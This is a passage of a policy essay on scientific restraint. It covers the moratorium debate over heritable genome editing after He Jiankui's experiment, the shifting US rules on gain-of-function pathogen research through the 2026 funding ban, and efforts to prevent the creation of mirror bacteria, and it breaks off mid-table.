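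The argument is good, though it partly applies to any new treatment, since someone always has to be the first patient. But an adult patient can agree to the risk and does not usually pass it on. A moratorium that ends when heritable editing is "safe" may therefore last indefinitely, unless the people who set it say how much evidence from animals and embryos would be enough.

### He Jiankui's experiment

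He Jiankui, a Chinese physicist turned biologist, studied at Rice University and Stanford before joining a university in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. Some people naturally have a version of the gene that protects them against most forms of the virus.

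On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project, and the Associated Press reported that twin girls had already been born. He released videos about them and, on 28 November, spoke at a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong. A third child was born in 2019.

The medical case for the experiment was very weak. Doctors can already stop a father passing HIV to his child by washing his sperm before fertilization. He Jiankui's own data showed that he had not reproduced the natural protective change. One twin had alterations in both copies of the gene, but nobody had tested their effects. The other twin still had a working copy, so she was probably not resistant to HIV, yet He Jiankui had allowed the embryo to be implanted.

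Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. William Hurlbut and Matthew Porteus of Stanford said they had tried to dissuade him. Stephen Quake, his former adviser there, had advised him to get ethical approval. Months before the births, He Jiankui also told Quake and Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate in Massachusetts, about the pregnancy. Mello objected but remained an adviser to one of He's companies until after the news came out. Michael Deem, He's former adviser at Rice, was more closely involved, although Deem's lawyers denied that he had done research on human subjects. Stanford later found that its scientists had not taken part.

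None of these people alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. They may have thought that He would listen to them, or that he had the necessary approvals. There was also no obvious international body to tell. People in the field had enough information to discover the breach early, but no reliable way to act on it. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential way to report such research.

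Fear of disapproval did not deter He Jiankui, who seems to have expected fame. He had hired an American public relations adviser and prepared his announcement. Like Martin Cline, who had secretly tried gene therapy in 1980, he misled the people who were supposed to protect his patients. Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics approval.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Chinese rules from 2003 already forbade the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted the three men of practising medicine illegally.

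China closed this gap quickly. Since January 2021 its Civil Code has required research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and respect health, ethics and the public interest. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal, with a maximum sentence of seven years. China now has clearer penalties than many of the countries whose scientists condemned the breach. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethics guidelines that forbid clinical research on heritable editing.

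### The argument over a moratorium

The organizers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment but also called for a responsible path towards clinical trials. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues replied in *Nature* with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. The colleagues included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two leading developers of CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had organized the moratorium on recombinant DNA 45 years earlier.

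They wanted governments to promise publicly that they would allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it:

- gave public notice and spent about two years discussing the plan with other countries
- examined the medical, ethical and social arguments openly
- established that there was broad agreement within its own society

Under the plan, laboratory research on edited embryos could continue if nobody implanted them, and so could treatments that did not affect descendants. Each country would keep its right to decide for itself. This made the plan easier to accept than a treaty, but it also meant that one country could eventually go ahead with heritable editing even if all the others objected.

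Baltimore, who had led the 1975 conference with Berg, objected to the word "moratorium". He thought people would take it as a firm rule and find it hard to revise as the science changed. Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, did not sign either and preferred strict regulation. Other critics doubted that a declaration could stop someone like He, who had already ignored a clear professional consensus.

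The last objection is correct about a determined individual, but Lander and his colleagues were asking governments, not only scientists, to act. A public commitment might have made officials more likely to pass laws and look for violations. Baltimore's worry is also reasonable, given how long the Dutch "temporary" ban lasted. But the five-year term was meant to address it, and a statement that heritable editing is irresponsible "for now" has no clearer end.

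The scientific academies wrote detailed conditions instead. In 2020 an international commission they had set up advised against trying to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make edits reliably and without unwanted changes. It said the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases, in families with little or no chance of having a healthy child any other way. Such families are rare, because couples can usually test several IVF embryos and choose one without the disease. In 2023 the organizers of a third summit, in London, still considered heritable editing unacceptable.

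In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They cited safety problems and the lack of a medical need that justified the risk. Lanphier chaired the Alliance when he made his 2015 appeal, and its members still had the same interest in protecting treatments for existing patients. That interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but the members gave up little by supporting the moratorium.

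### National bans and the new companies

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. Eleven countries explicitly allowed laboratory research on edited embryos, and 23 prohibited it.

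The count shows broad agreement, but it includes guidelines and treaties as well as criminal laws. A formal prohibition may carry no penalty, as China found in 2018. The bans also differ in what it would take to lift them.

| Country | How it prevents births from edited embryos | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The embryology Act limits which embryos a clinic may implant | Parliament changes the law |
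| Germany | A 1990 law makes altering inheritable DNA a crime | Parliament changes the law |
| China | Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime since 2021 | The legislature changes the law |
| United States | A clause in the annual spending law stops the drug regulator from considering applications | Congress leaves the clause out |

The American restraint on heritable editing resembles the lapse of the Ethics Advisory Board. A clinical trial needs the regulator's permission, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the regulator from spending money to consider one that involves heritable editing. Unlike the stem-cell rules, this ban affects private companies, because they need permission regardless of who funds them. But it does not cover laboratory research that stops short of a pregnancy, and it would end if Congress did not renew it.

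In 2015 Britain loosened its rules for one carefully defined purpose, when Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation, which replaces the mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children. The HFEA licenses the clinic and approves each case. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Williams, in *Bioethics Council*, reported in 2018 that the Nuffield Council considered editing embryos acceptable in some circumstances but did not recommend an immediate change in the law, which forbade it.

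John Zhang, an American doctor who ran a fertility clinic in New York, had avoided this wait. In 2016 he announced the birth of a boy after a similar procedure. He had transferred the embryo in Mexico because the United States did not allow the procedure. A national ban that stops a procedure at home may therefore move it abroad, especially if patients can pay to travel.

This matters more now that companies want to edit embryos. In 2025 Manhattan Genomics, a New York company co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, announced plans to correct genes that cause disease. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, was also interested in giving children advantages unrelated to disease. Preventive, a San Francisco company led by the CRISPR scientist Lucas Harrington, raised about $30 million. Its backers included Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

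The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked for countries where it could do the work, including the United Arab Emirates. The company said it wanted to establish whether the method was safe before trying to make a baby. None of the three companies had announced a pregnancy when these plans became public. Their research could produce the evidence about accuracy that scientists asked for in 2015, but having investors gives them a reason to judge that evidence generously.

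Legislators have so far kept embryo research separate from heritable editing. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted to let scientists create embryos for research, but left in place the ban on changing the DNA of future generations. Opponents of the new law warned that it would lead to "designer babies", according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

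## Gain-of-function research: pauses imposed, lifted and imposed again

In 2011 two research teams told scientific journals that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams, both of which had NIH funding, wanted to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic.

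Biologists use "gain of function" broadly, but in this debate it refers only to experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The US government has restrained these experiments mainly through funding conditions, as it did with embryo research, but it has rewritten the conditions every few years.

### The H5N1 papers and the 2012 pause

*Science* and *Nature* sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had set up in 2004 after several published studies raised fears of misuse (Resnik, 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. It could not enforce this, and nobody had a system for passing the missing details to health officials who might need them. In March 2012, after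 reading revised manuscripts, the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

Meanwhile, on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on attempts to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, so that governments and the public could discuss the risks. The pause bound only the signatories, who included the leading groups in the field. Sixty days was not enough, and the pause lasted about a year. In January 2013 the researchers announced that work could resume in countries that had decided on their rules, but that anyone in the United States or with American funding should wait.

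The U.S. government released new policies on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that scientists would face new requirements to get federal funding for experiments with H5N1 and 14 other dangerous agents.

As far as anyone knows, the signatories kept their promise without inspections. This was easier than it might have been because the two disputed studies were finished and the signatories' main rivals had stopped too. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it ended before anyone had established how dangerous the experiments were.

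### The funding pause of 2014

In September 2014 the government extended its oversight to universities. Scientists would have to tell their employers about worrying projects, and the employers would have to evaluate those projects or risk losing federal money (Medical Xpress, 2014). Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on 15 listed pathogens and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention.

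Accidents that summer had already made this look inadequate. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, a CDC laboratory had unknowingly sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus had turned up on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that good laboratories do not make serious mistakes.

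On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had federal grants or private money to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, later said that the pause initially halted 21 projects and that NIH exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

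The exemptions suggest that the first definition was too broad. MERS researchers, for example, wanted a virus that would make mice ill so that they could test drugs and vaccines. Such a virus is not necessarily more dangerous to people, but the pause covered work that made a virus more harmful to any mammal.

Officials intended the pause to last until they had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. At their request, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote an assessment of more than 1,000 pages. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department, Health and Human Services, introduced a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process could be stronger.

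### What the experiments might prevent, and what they might cause

Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, argued in 2012 that "the benefits of such experiments and the resulting knowledge outweigh the risks". He thought a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, so scientists needed to prepare for one. If they knew which changes helped H5N1 spread between mammals, they could look for them in wild viruses and start work on vaccines earlier.

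In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime opponent of the research, quotes this argument and replies that the experiments could not predict the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus rather than H5N1. He also complains that nobody analysed the risks and benefits before the work began, and that the Gryphon report never weighed them against each other.

The failure to predict COVID-19 is weak evidence against gain-of-function research on flu, which was never meant to predict coronaviruses. Influenza specialists also say that health agencies have used the results to judge which new bird flu strains need a vaccine. But the effect of a mutation can depend on the rest of the virus, and different mutations can have the same effect, so a wild virus without the known mutations may still be dangerous. Vaccine makers also have to match the strain that people are catching.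 The experiments probably help with surveillance, but this does not show that they are necessary.

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 2014 paper in *mBio* by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby. They started with the infection rate among workers in American high-containment laboratories, about two infections for every 1,000 years of a laboratory's operation. They assumed a 5 to 60 percent chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory would cause a pandemic in a year of such work.

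The estimated average number of deaths for each year of work in one laboratory ranged from 2,000, assuming a pandemic would kill 20 million people, to 1.4 million at the high end.

Small risks also add up across laboratories. Klotz and Edward Sylvester calculated in 2012 that if each of 42 laboratories had a 0.3 percent chance per year of letting a dangerous pathogen escape, the chance of at least one escape within 13 years would be about 80 percent. Most escapes would not cause a pandemic. Resnik notes that SARS escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the epidemic of 2003–2004, infecting nine people and killing one, but spread no further.

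Fouchier objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby had applied an average from many kinds of laboratory to his own, where staff were vaccinated against H5N1 and worked under extra precautions. He calculated that the kind of accident they feared should happen there less than once in 33 billion years.

His objection to the average is fair, but his own figure is not believable. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is valid only if they fail independently, and a single unforeseen mistake can defeat several of them. The CDC workers who shipped H5N1, for example, thought they were handling a much milder virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is more useful because it starts from recorded infections, though its highest figure is 700 times its lowest. Little direct evidence exists on how easily an altered flu virus would spread among people, and collecting it by experiment would be unethical.

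### Which experiments count

Officials could restrict work on a list of pathogens. Such a list is clear but misses new pathogens. They could instead restrict experiments that would have dangerous results, but scientists would then have to predict those results. US rules have combined these approaches in different ways.

| Policy | What brought an experiment under it |
|---|---|
| Dual-use rules, from 2012 | It used one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and might have one of seven listed effects |
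| Funding pause, 2014 | It was likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air |
| Review framework, 2017 | It might enhance a pathogen that was probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people; surveillance and vaccine work did not count |
| Oversight policy, 2024 | It used a pathogen on a longer list and might have a listed effect, or it might give any pathogen greater pandemic potential |
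| Funding ban, 2026 | It might have one of seven harmful outcomes in any biological agent, with serious consequences for society |

The 2017 framework was so narrow that, by most counts, only three projects reached the department's review committee in roughly the first five years. NIH staff first had to decide that a proposal met the definition and refer it to the committee. The committee approved influenza projects led by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but it worked in private, and the public learned of the approvals from *Science* in early 2019. There may have been few reviews because scientists rarely proposed such experiments, or because NIH rarely recognized them.

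An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, became the main example of the second possibility. Under the grant, EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study bat coronaviruses. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. But NIH maintained that the work fell outside the 2017 framework, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. It also said the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have been its source.

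Senator Rand Paul accused Fauci of lying to the Senate when Fauci said that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. The two were using different definitions. In the disputed experiment, an altered virus had gained a harmful property in mice, which made the work gain-of-function research in the ordinary biological sense. Fauci was using the government's narrower definition, which excluded the experiment because nobody yet knew whether the viruses could infect people. That definition was too narrow, whether or not the experiment had any connection to the pandemic.

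The requirement that a pathogen be highly virulent left another gap. COVID-19 kills a small share of the people who catch it, but it spreads so easily that it has killed more than seven million. In 2022 the advisory board drafted a proposal to also review work on pathogens with lower fatality rates, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

### How COVID-19 changed the politics

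Before 2020 the dispute mostly involved virologists, biosecurity specialists and the officials who funded them. The argument over the origin of COVID-19 brought in Congress and the wider public. Resnik writes that most scientists initially thought the virus had passed from animals to people, but many later thought it might have escaped from the Wuhan institute. Others still think the evidence favours an animal origin. China has restricted investigators' access to data and to the institute, so the question may never be answered conclusively.

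Suspicion of a laboratory leak strengthened support for limits on gain-of-function research, but Resnik points out that a leak would not have required anyone to alter the virus. Scientists could have collected it from animals and caught it while studying it. A ban on enhancing viruses would not prevent such an accident, but safer laboratories might.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy to replace the 2017 framework and the older dual-use rules. The policy followed concern about the pandemic and US-funded work in Wuhan, but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It used the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" had proved too vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

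Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus. He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, complained of substantial new burdens on researchers and the committees that would review their work.

Universities had a year to prepare for the Biden policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In April 2025 the new Trump administration replaced the federal COVID-19 information site with a page arguing that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. On 5 May, President Trump ordered a new policy.

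### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The executive order required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a replacement policy, which was due within 120 days. Two days after the order, NIH stopped considering new grants for such work, according to Reason (2025). NIH then ended support for existing projects in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended the other existing projects, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

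NIH's suspension of 40 projects in 2025 was too broad if its aim was to prevent a laboratory-made pandemic. About half the projects involved tuberculosis, according to a translated *Science* report in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

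The replacement policy was more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of pausing it. The ban covers any experiment that aims to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and re-creating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supports the ban and notes that most of the outcomes come from a 2004 report.

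A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers experiments with a lower chance of these outcomes. A scientist who wants federal funding for one goes through the following steps:

1. The scientist states in writing whether the experiment falls into either category.
2. The scientist and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits, and plan changes to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous research.
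3. A single government-wide board examines the plan and advises the funding agency.
4. If the agency funds the work, the institution checks it at least once a year.
5. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is outside both categories. This would improve on the 2017 framework, under which the committee saw only what NIH sent it. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that false statements could also lead to claims under fraud law.

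The board is less independent than the policy's term "third-party" suggests, because funding agencies set it up and it makes its recommendations to them. Reason observed in 2025 that independent public oversight outside the funding department would require an act of Congress.

The line between "potential" research and banned research is also unclear. Mondaq calls the distinction critical, but it depends on whether experts see a "substantial risk" of a harmful outcome or only a more than trivial chance of one. Under the policy, the benefits of some research can never justify its risks, yet a footnote instructs reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether an experiment is illegal to fund.

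Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, said "the error bars" on how agencies might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

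In August 2026 NIH proposed stronger biosafety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a draft policy that would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 and their revisions, covering all biohazards while reducing requirements for low-risk work. Unlike the gain-of-function ban, the policy would apply to accidents with natural viruses.

After the ban, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the projects suspended in 2025 on hold until the review board existed and agencies had issued their guidance. The board was due in October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so their deadline was either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

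### Foreign and privately funded laboratories

A funding condition gives the government some influence over a foreign laboratory, but only while it is paying. NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and did not get them, and in 2023 the US government barred the institute from its funding for ten years. The 2026 policy ends all support for research in countries of concern. That keeps American money out of experiments there, but it also removes any contractual right to ask about them. The policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research but cannot require it. The Biological Weapons Convention does not require a halt either, because it allows such experiments for peaceful purposes.

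American rules may still influence other governments. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate in 2024 that the US system for overseeing pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz (2024)).

The Dutch government instead tried to apply export controls to Fouchier's H5N1 paper. In 2012 it told him that he needed a licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States, because this would be an export of sensitive technology. Joseph Meyer had made a similar argument against American cryptographers in 1977. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence within days. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

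An export licence requirement applies regardless of who funded the research, so it can cover work that a funding condition misses. But Fouchier needed a licence only after he had made the virus, so the requirement could have kept his methods from foreign readers but could not have prevented an accident in Rotterdam.

Privately funded research inside the United States can also escape federal review. NIH had not reviewed a hybrid coronavirus study that Boston University researchers posted in 2022. The university said it did not need NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

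Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes federal life-science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function research every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though refusing may count against it if it later seeks federal money. A company that never seeks federal money therefore has little to lose by refusing. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

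## Mirror bacteria: restraint before the organism exists

Scientists are trying to agree on restraint in mirror bacteria research before anyone can make the organism. Governments started writing rules for gain-of-function research only after virologists had made dangerous new flu strains.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed proteins and left-handed DNA. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that such a bacterium could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once. Someone would have to make one in a laboratory, which nobody has done yet.

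Such a bacterium would work much like an ordinary one, but other organisms might have little defence against it. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have those shapes reversed. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body kills them. If the body barely responded to a mirror bacterium, the bacterium could keep multiplying until its host died. Other animals and plants also rely on molecular shapes to defend themselves, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect many species.

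Outside the body, a mirror bacterium would be immune to the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have less food, because many nutrients also have a handedness, but it could still use some that have none.

### The December 2024 warning

Scientists had noticed the danger long before. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science* warning that anyone synthesizing life should "consider these matters in detail before getting started". Others saw the same isolation from ordinary life as an advantage. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis described mirror life as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, synthetic biologists who met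 in Virginia in 2019 still did not realize how quickly the technology was advancing.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) was the first warning based on a thorough assessment of the risks. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China and the United States, and most had initially doubted that the risk was serious. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been one of four leaders of a mirror-cell project with a large US government grant, according to a column in Mint. In 2023 she gave up the goal of making a mirror cell. Church was also one of the paper's authors.

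Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, they recommended that:

- nobody permit research that aims to create a mirror bacterium, even a weakened one
- funders announce that they will not support such research
- governments and scientists take steps to prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, or of enough mirror proteins to build a cell
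- governments consider further laws and a system for monitoring purchases of mirror DNA and RNA components

They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, such as drugs, and thought most research on synthetic cells should continue. Scientists could also study how immune systems react to mirror molecules, as long as they did not make a mirror bacterium or its key precursors.

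This proposal falls between a moratorium and a ban. It has no planned end, but the scientists who made it said what kind of evidence would change their minds. That evidence may be hard to get, because the most direct test of the danger would require making the organism.

The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 dealt with a similar problem by agreeing to use weakened bacteria. Adamala and colleagues rejected this solution for mirror bacteria because a weakened organism might evolve or escape through human error. Even if it did neither, another laboratory could remove the safeguards or use the published method to make a bacterium without them.

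### What funders and governments have done since

Supporters of the warning held discussions at Asilomar in February 2025, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that the Asilomar and Paris meetings won support for developing rules from hundreds of scientists, ethicists, officials and others. The Manchester participants discussed which research the rules should forbid. Scientists still disagreed about what to forbid after a meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by some of the meeting's hosts.

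International bodies have mostly issued advice. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define limits on the research. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium.

According to ECOticias, two American philanthropies, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, have ruled out grants for attempts to make mirror organisms. In July 2026 the U.S. government included "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

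| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| No US federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Adopted as a funding condition |
| No funding from two American philanthropies | Announced by each of them |
| A commitment by funders worldwide | Urged |
| A global moratorium | Urged |
| A UN-backed forum to define limits | Urged |
| Monitoring of purchases | Urged |
| A national law that covers private laboratories | None, according to a September report in 虎嗅网 |

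The American rule does not make clear whether it covers work on components of mirror organisms. It mentions mirror organisms only in footnotes and does not name mirror genomes or any other component, so coverage depends on how reviewers interpret the vague phrase "substantial risk". The rule does not cover purely computational research unless the research involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern.

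More detailed proposals may follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. Their involvement could help the group influence important funders, although all four serve as individuals.

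These endorsements are not all independent. Two of the co-chairs signed the 2024 warning. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the warning's authors use to organize discussions, provides the group's secretariat and asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a science-diplomacy organization in Geneva, links the recent campaign to philanthropies concerned with threats to human survival. These ties do not make the warning wrong, but a review by outsiders is better evidence than another meeting of supporters. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety conducted an outside review in 2025 and supported the main findings.

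### How likely the harm is

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the warning exaggerates the danger. He told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so far in advance.

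A mirror bacterium would have less to eat than its competitors but also fewer predators. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the nutritional disadvantage but argue that nutrients without a handedness are common enough, both in the environment and inside possible hosts, for ordinary bacteria to grow on them, and that escaping predators might make up for the remaining disadvantage. The bacterium might also lack the molecular tools that many germs use to attack a particular host, though Adamala and colleagues think it might not need them if the immune system failed to stop it.

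Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Ordinary viruses could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, because they depend on their host's molecular machinery. In experiments, isolated mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies, though a whole bacterium might provoke other defences. The prediction that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems is much more speculative. The Straits Times article supports restraint but concedes that nobody can confirm the worst predictions without making the organism.

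Antibiotics and vaccines would probably protect only some of the possible victims of mirror bacteria. The WHO expects a few existing antibiotics to work and thinks scientists could develop new ones and vaccines. But doctors would have trouble supplying them to everyone, and nobody could treat all the wild animals and plants at risk.

Restraint can be justified even if harm is unlikely, because the known benefits of mirror bacteria are small. The bacteria might manufacture mirror molecules cheaply, but chemists can already make many of those molecules without them. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a method they had developed for gain-of-function experiments and concluded that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* emphasizes the opportunities more and notes that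 most discussion has concerned the dangers. But opportunities that scientists can pursue in other ways are a weak reason to accept a risk that might be irreversible.

### Where to draw the line

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to forbid all mirror biology. Dialysis patients already take etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. The body breaks mirror molecules down slowly, so they can work for longer. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China warned in *Nature* that some might be toxic or become pollutants, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. But these molecules cannot reproduce as bacteria can, and regulators have long experience with harmful chemicals.

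The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine and industry, but building one would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Zhu is trying to build one and hopes that mirror-image research will lead to enzymes that break down plastic. According to WHO, some scientists think nobody should make a mirror ribosome. Adamala and colleagues did not name it among the components they wanted to stop people from making.

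A rule against making mirror ribosomes would leave a wide margin of safety, but scientists would have to give up a useful tool because of what others might later do with it. If the rule covered only the finished bacterium, it would restrict very little research, but the organism would already exist by the time anyone had broken the rule.

Gérard Escher, a senior adviser at GESDA, favours a few clear, narrow prohibitions. The Singapore hosts suggest increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to a living organism. This approach could adapt to new discoveries, but someone would have to judge how close each project was. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

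A ban on specific objects, such as a complete mirror genome, would be easier to enforce than a ban on research "with the goal of" creating a mirror bacterium. An inspector could look for the genome without deciding why a scientist wanted it. Goals are hard to verify from outside, as the history of the biological weapons treaty shows, and a laboratory could describe the same experiment as drug development.

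Scientists have to help set the limits, because few other people understand the experiments. But Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect their own research even if it would help someone make mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning gave up a research goal of their own, while a limit on mirror ribosomes would affect projects that laboratories are pursuing now.

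### Why the restraint has held so far

The Mint column, which explained why calls for an AI pause had failed, attributed the success with mirror life to five conditions. According to the column, scientists might still be trying to make mirror organisms if any one of these had been missing. The five conditions fit the facts to different degrees.

| Proposed condition | Evidence for it | Complication |
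|---|---|---|
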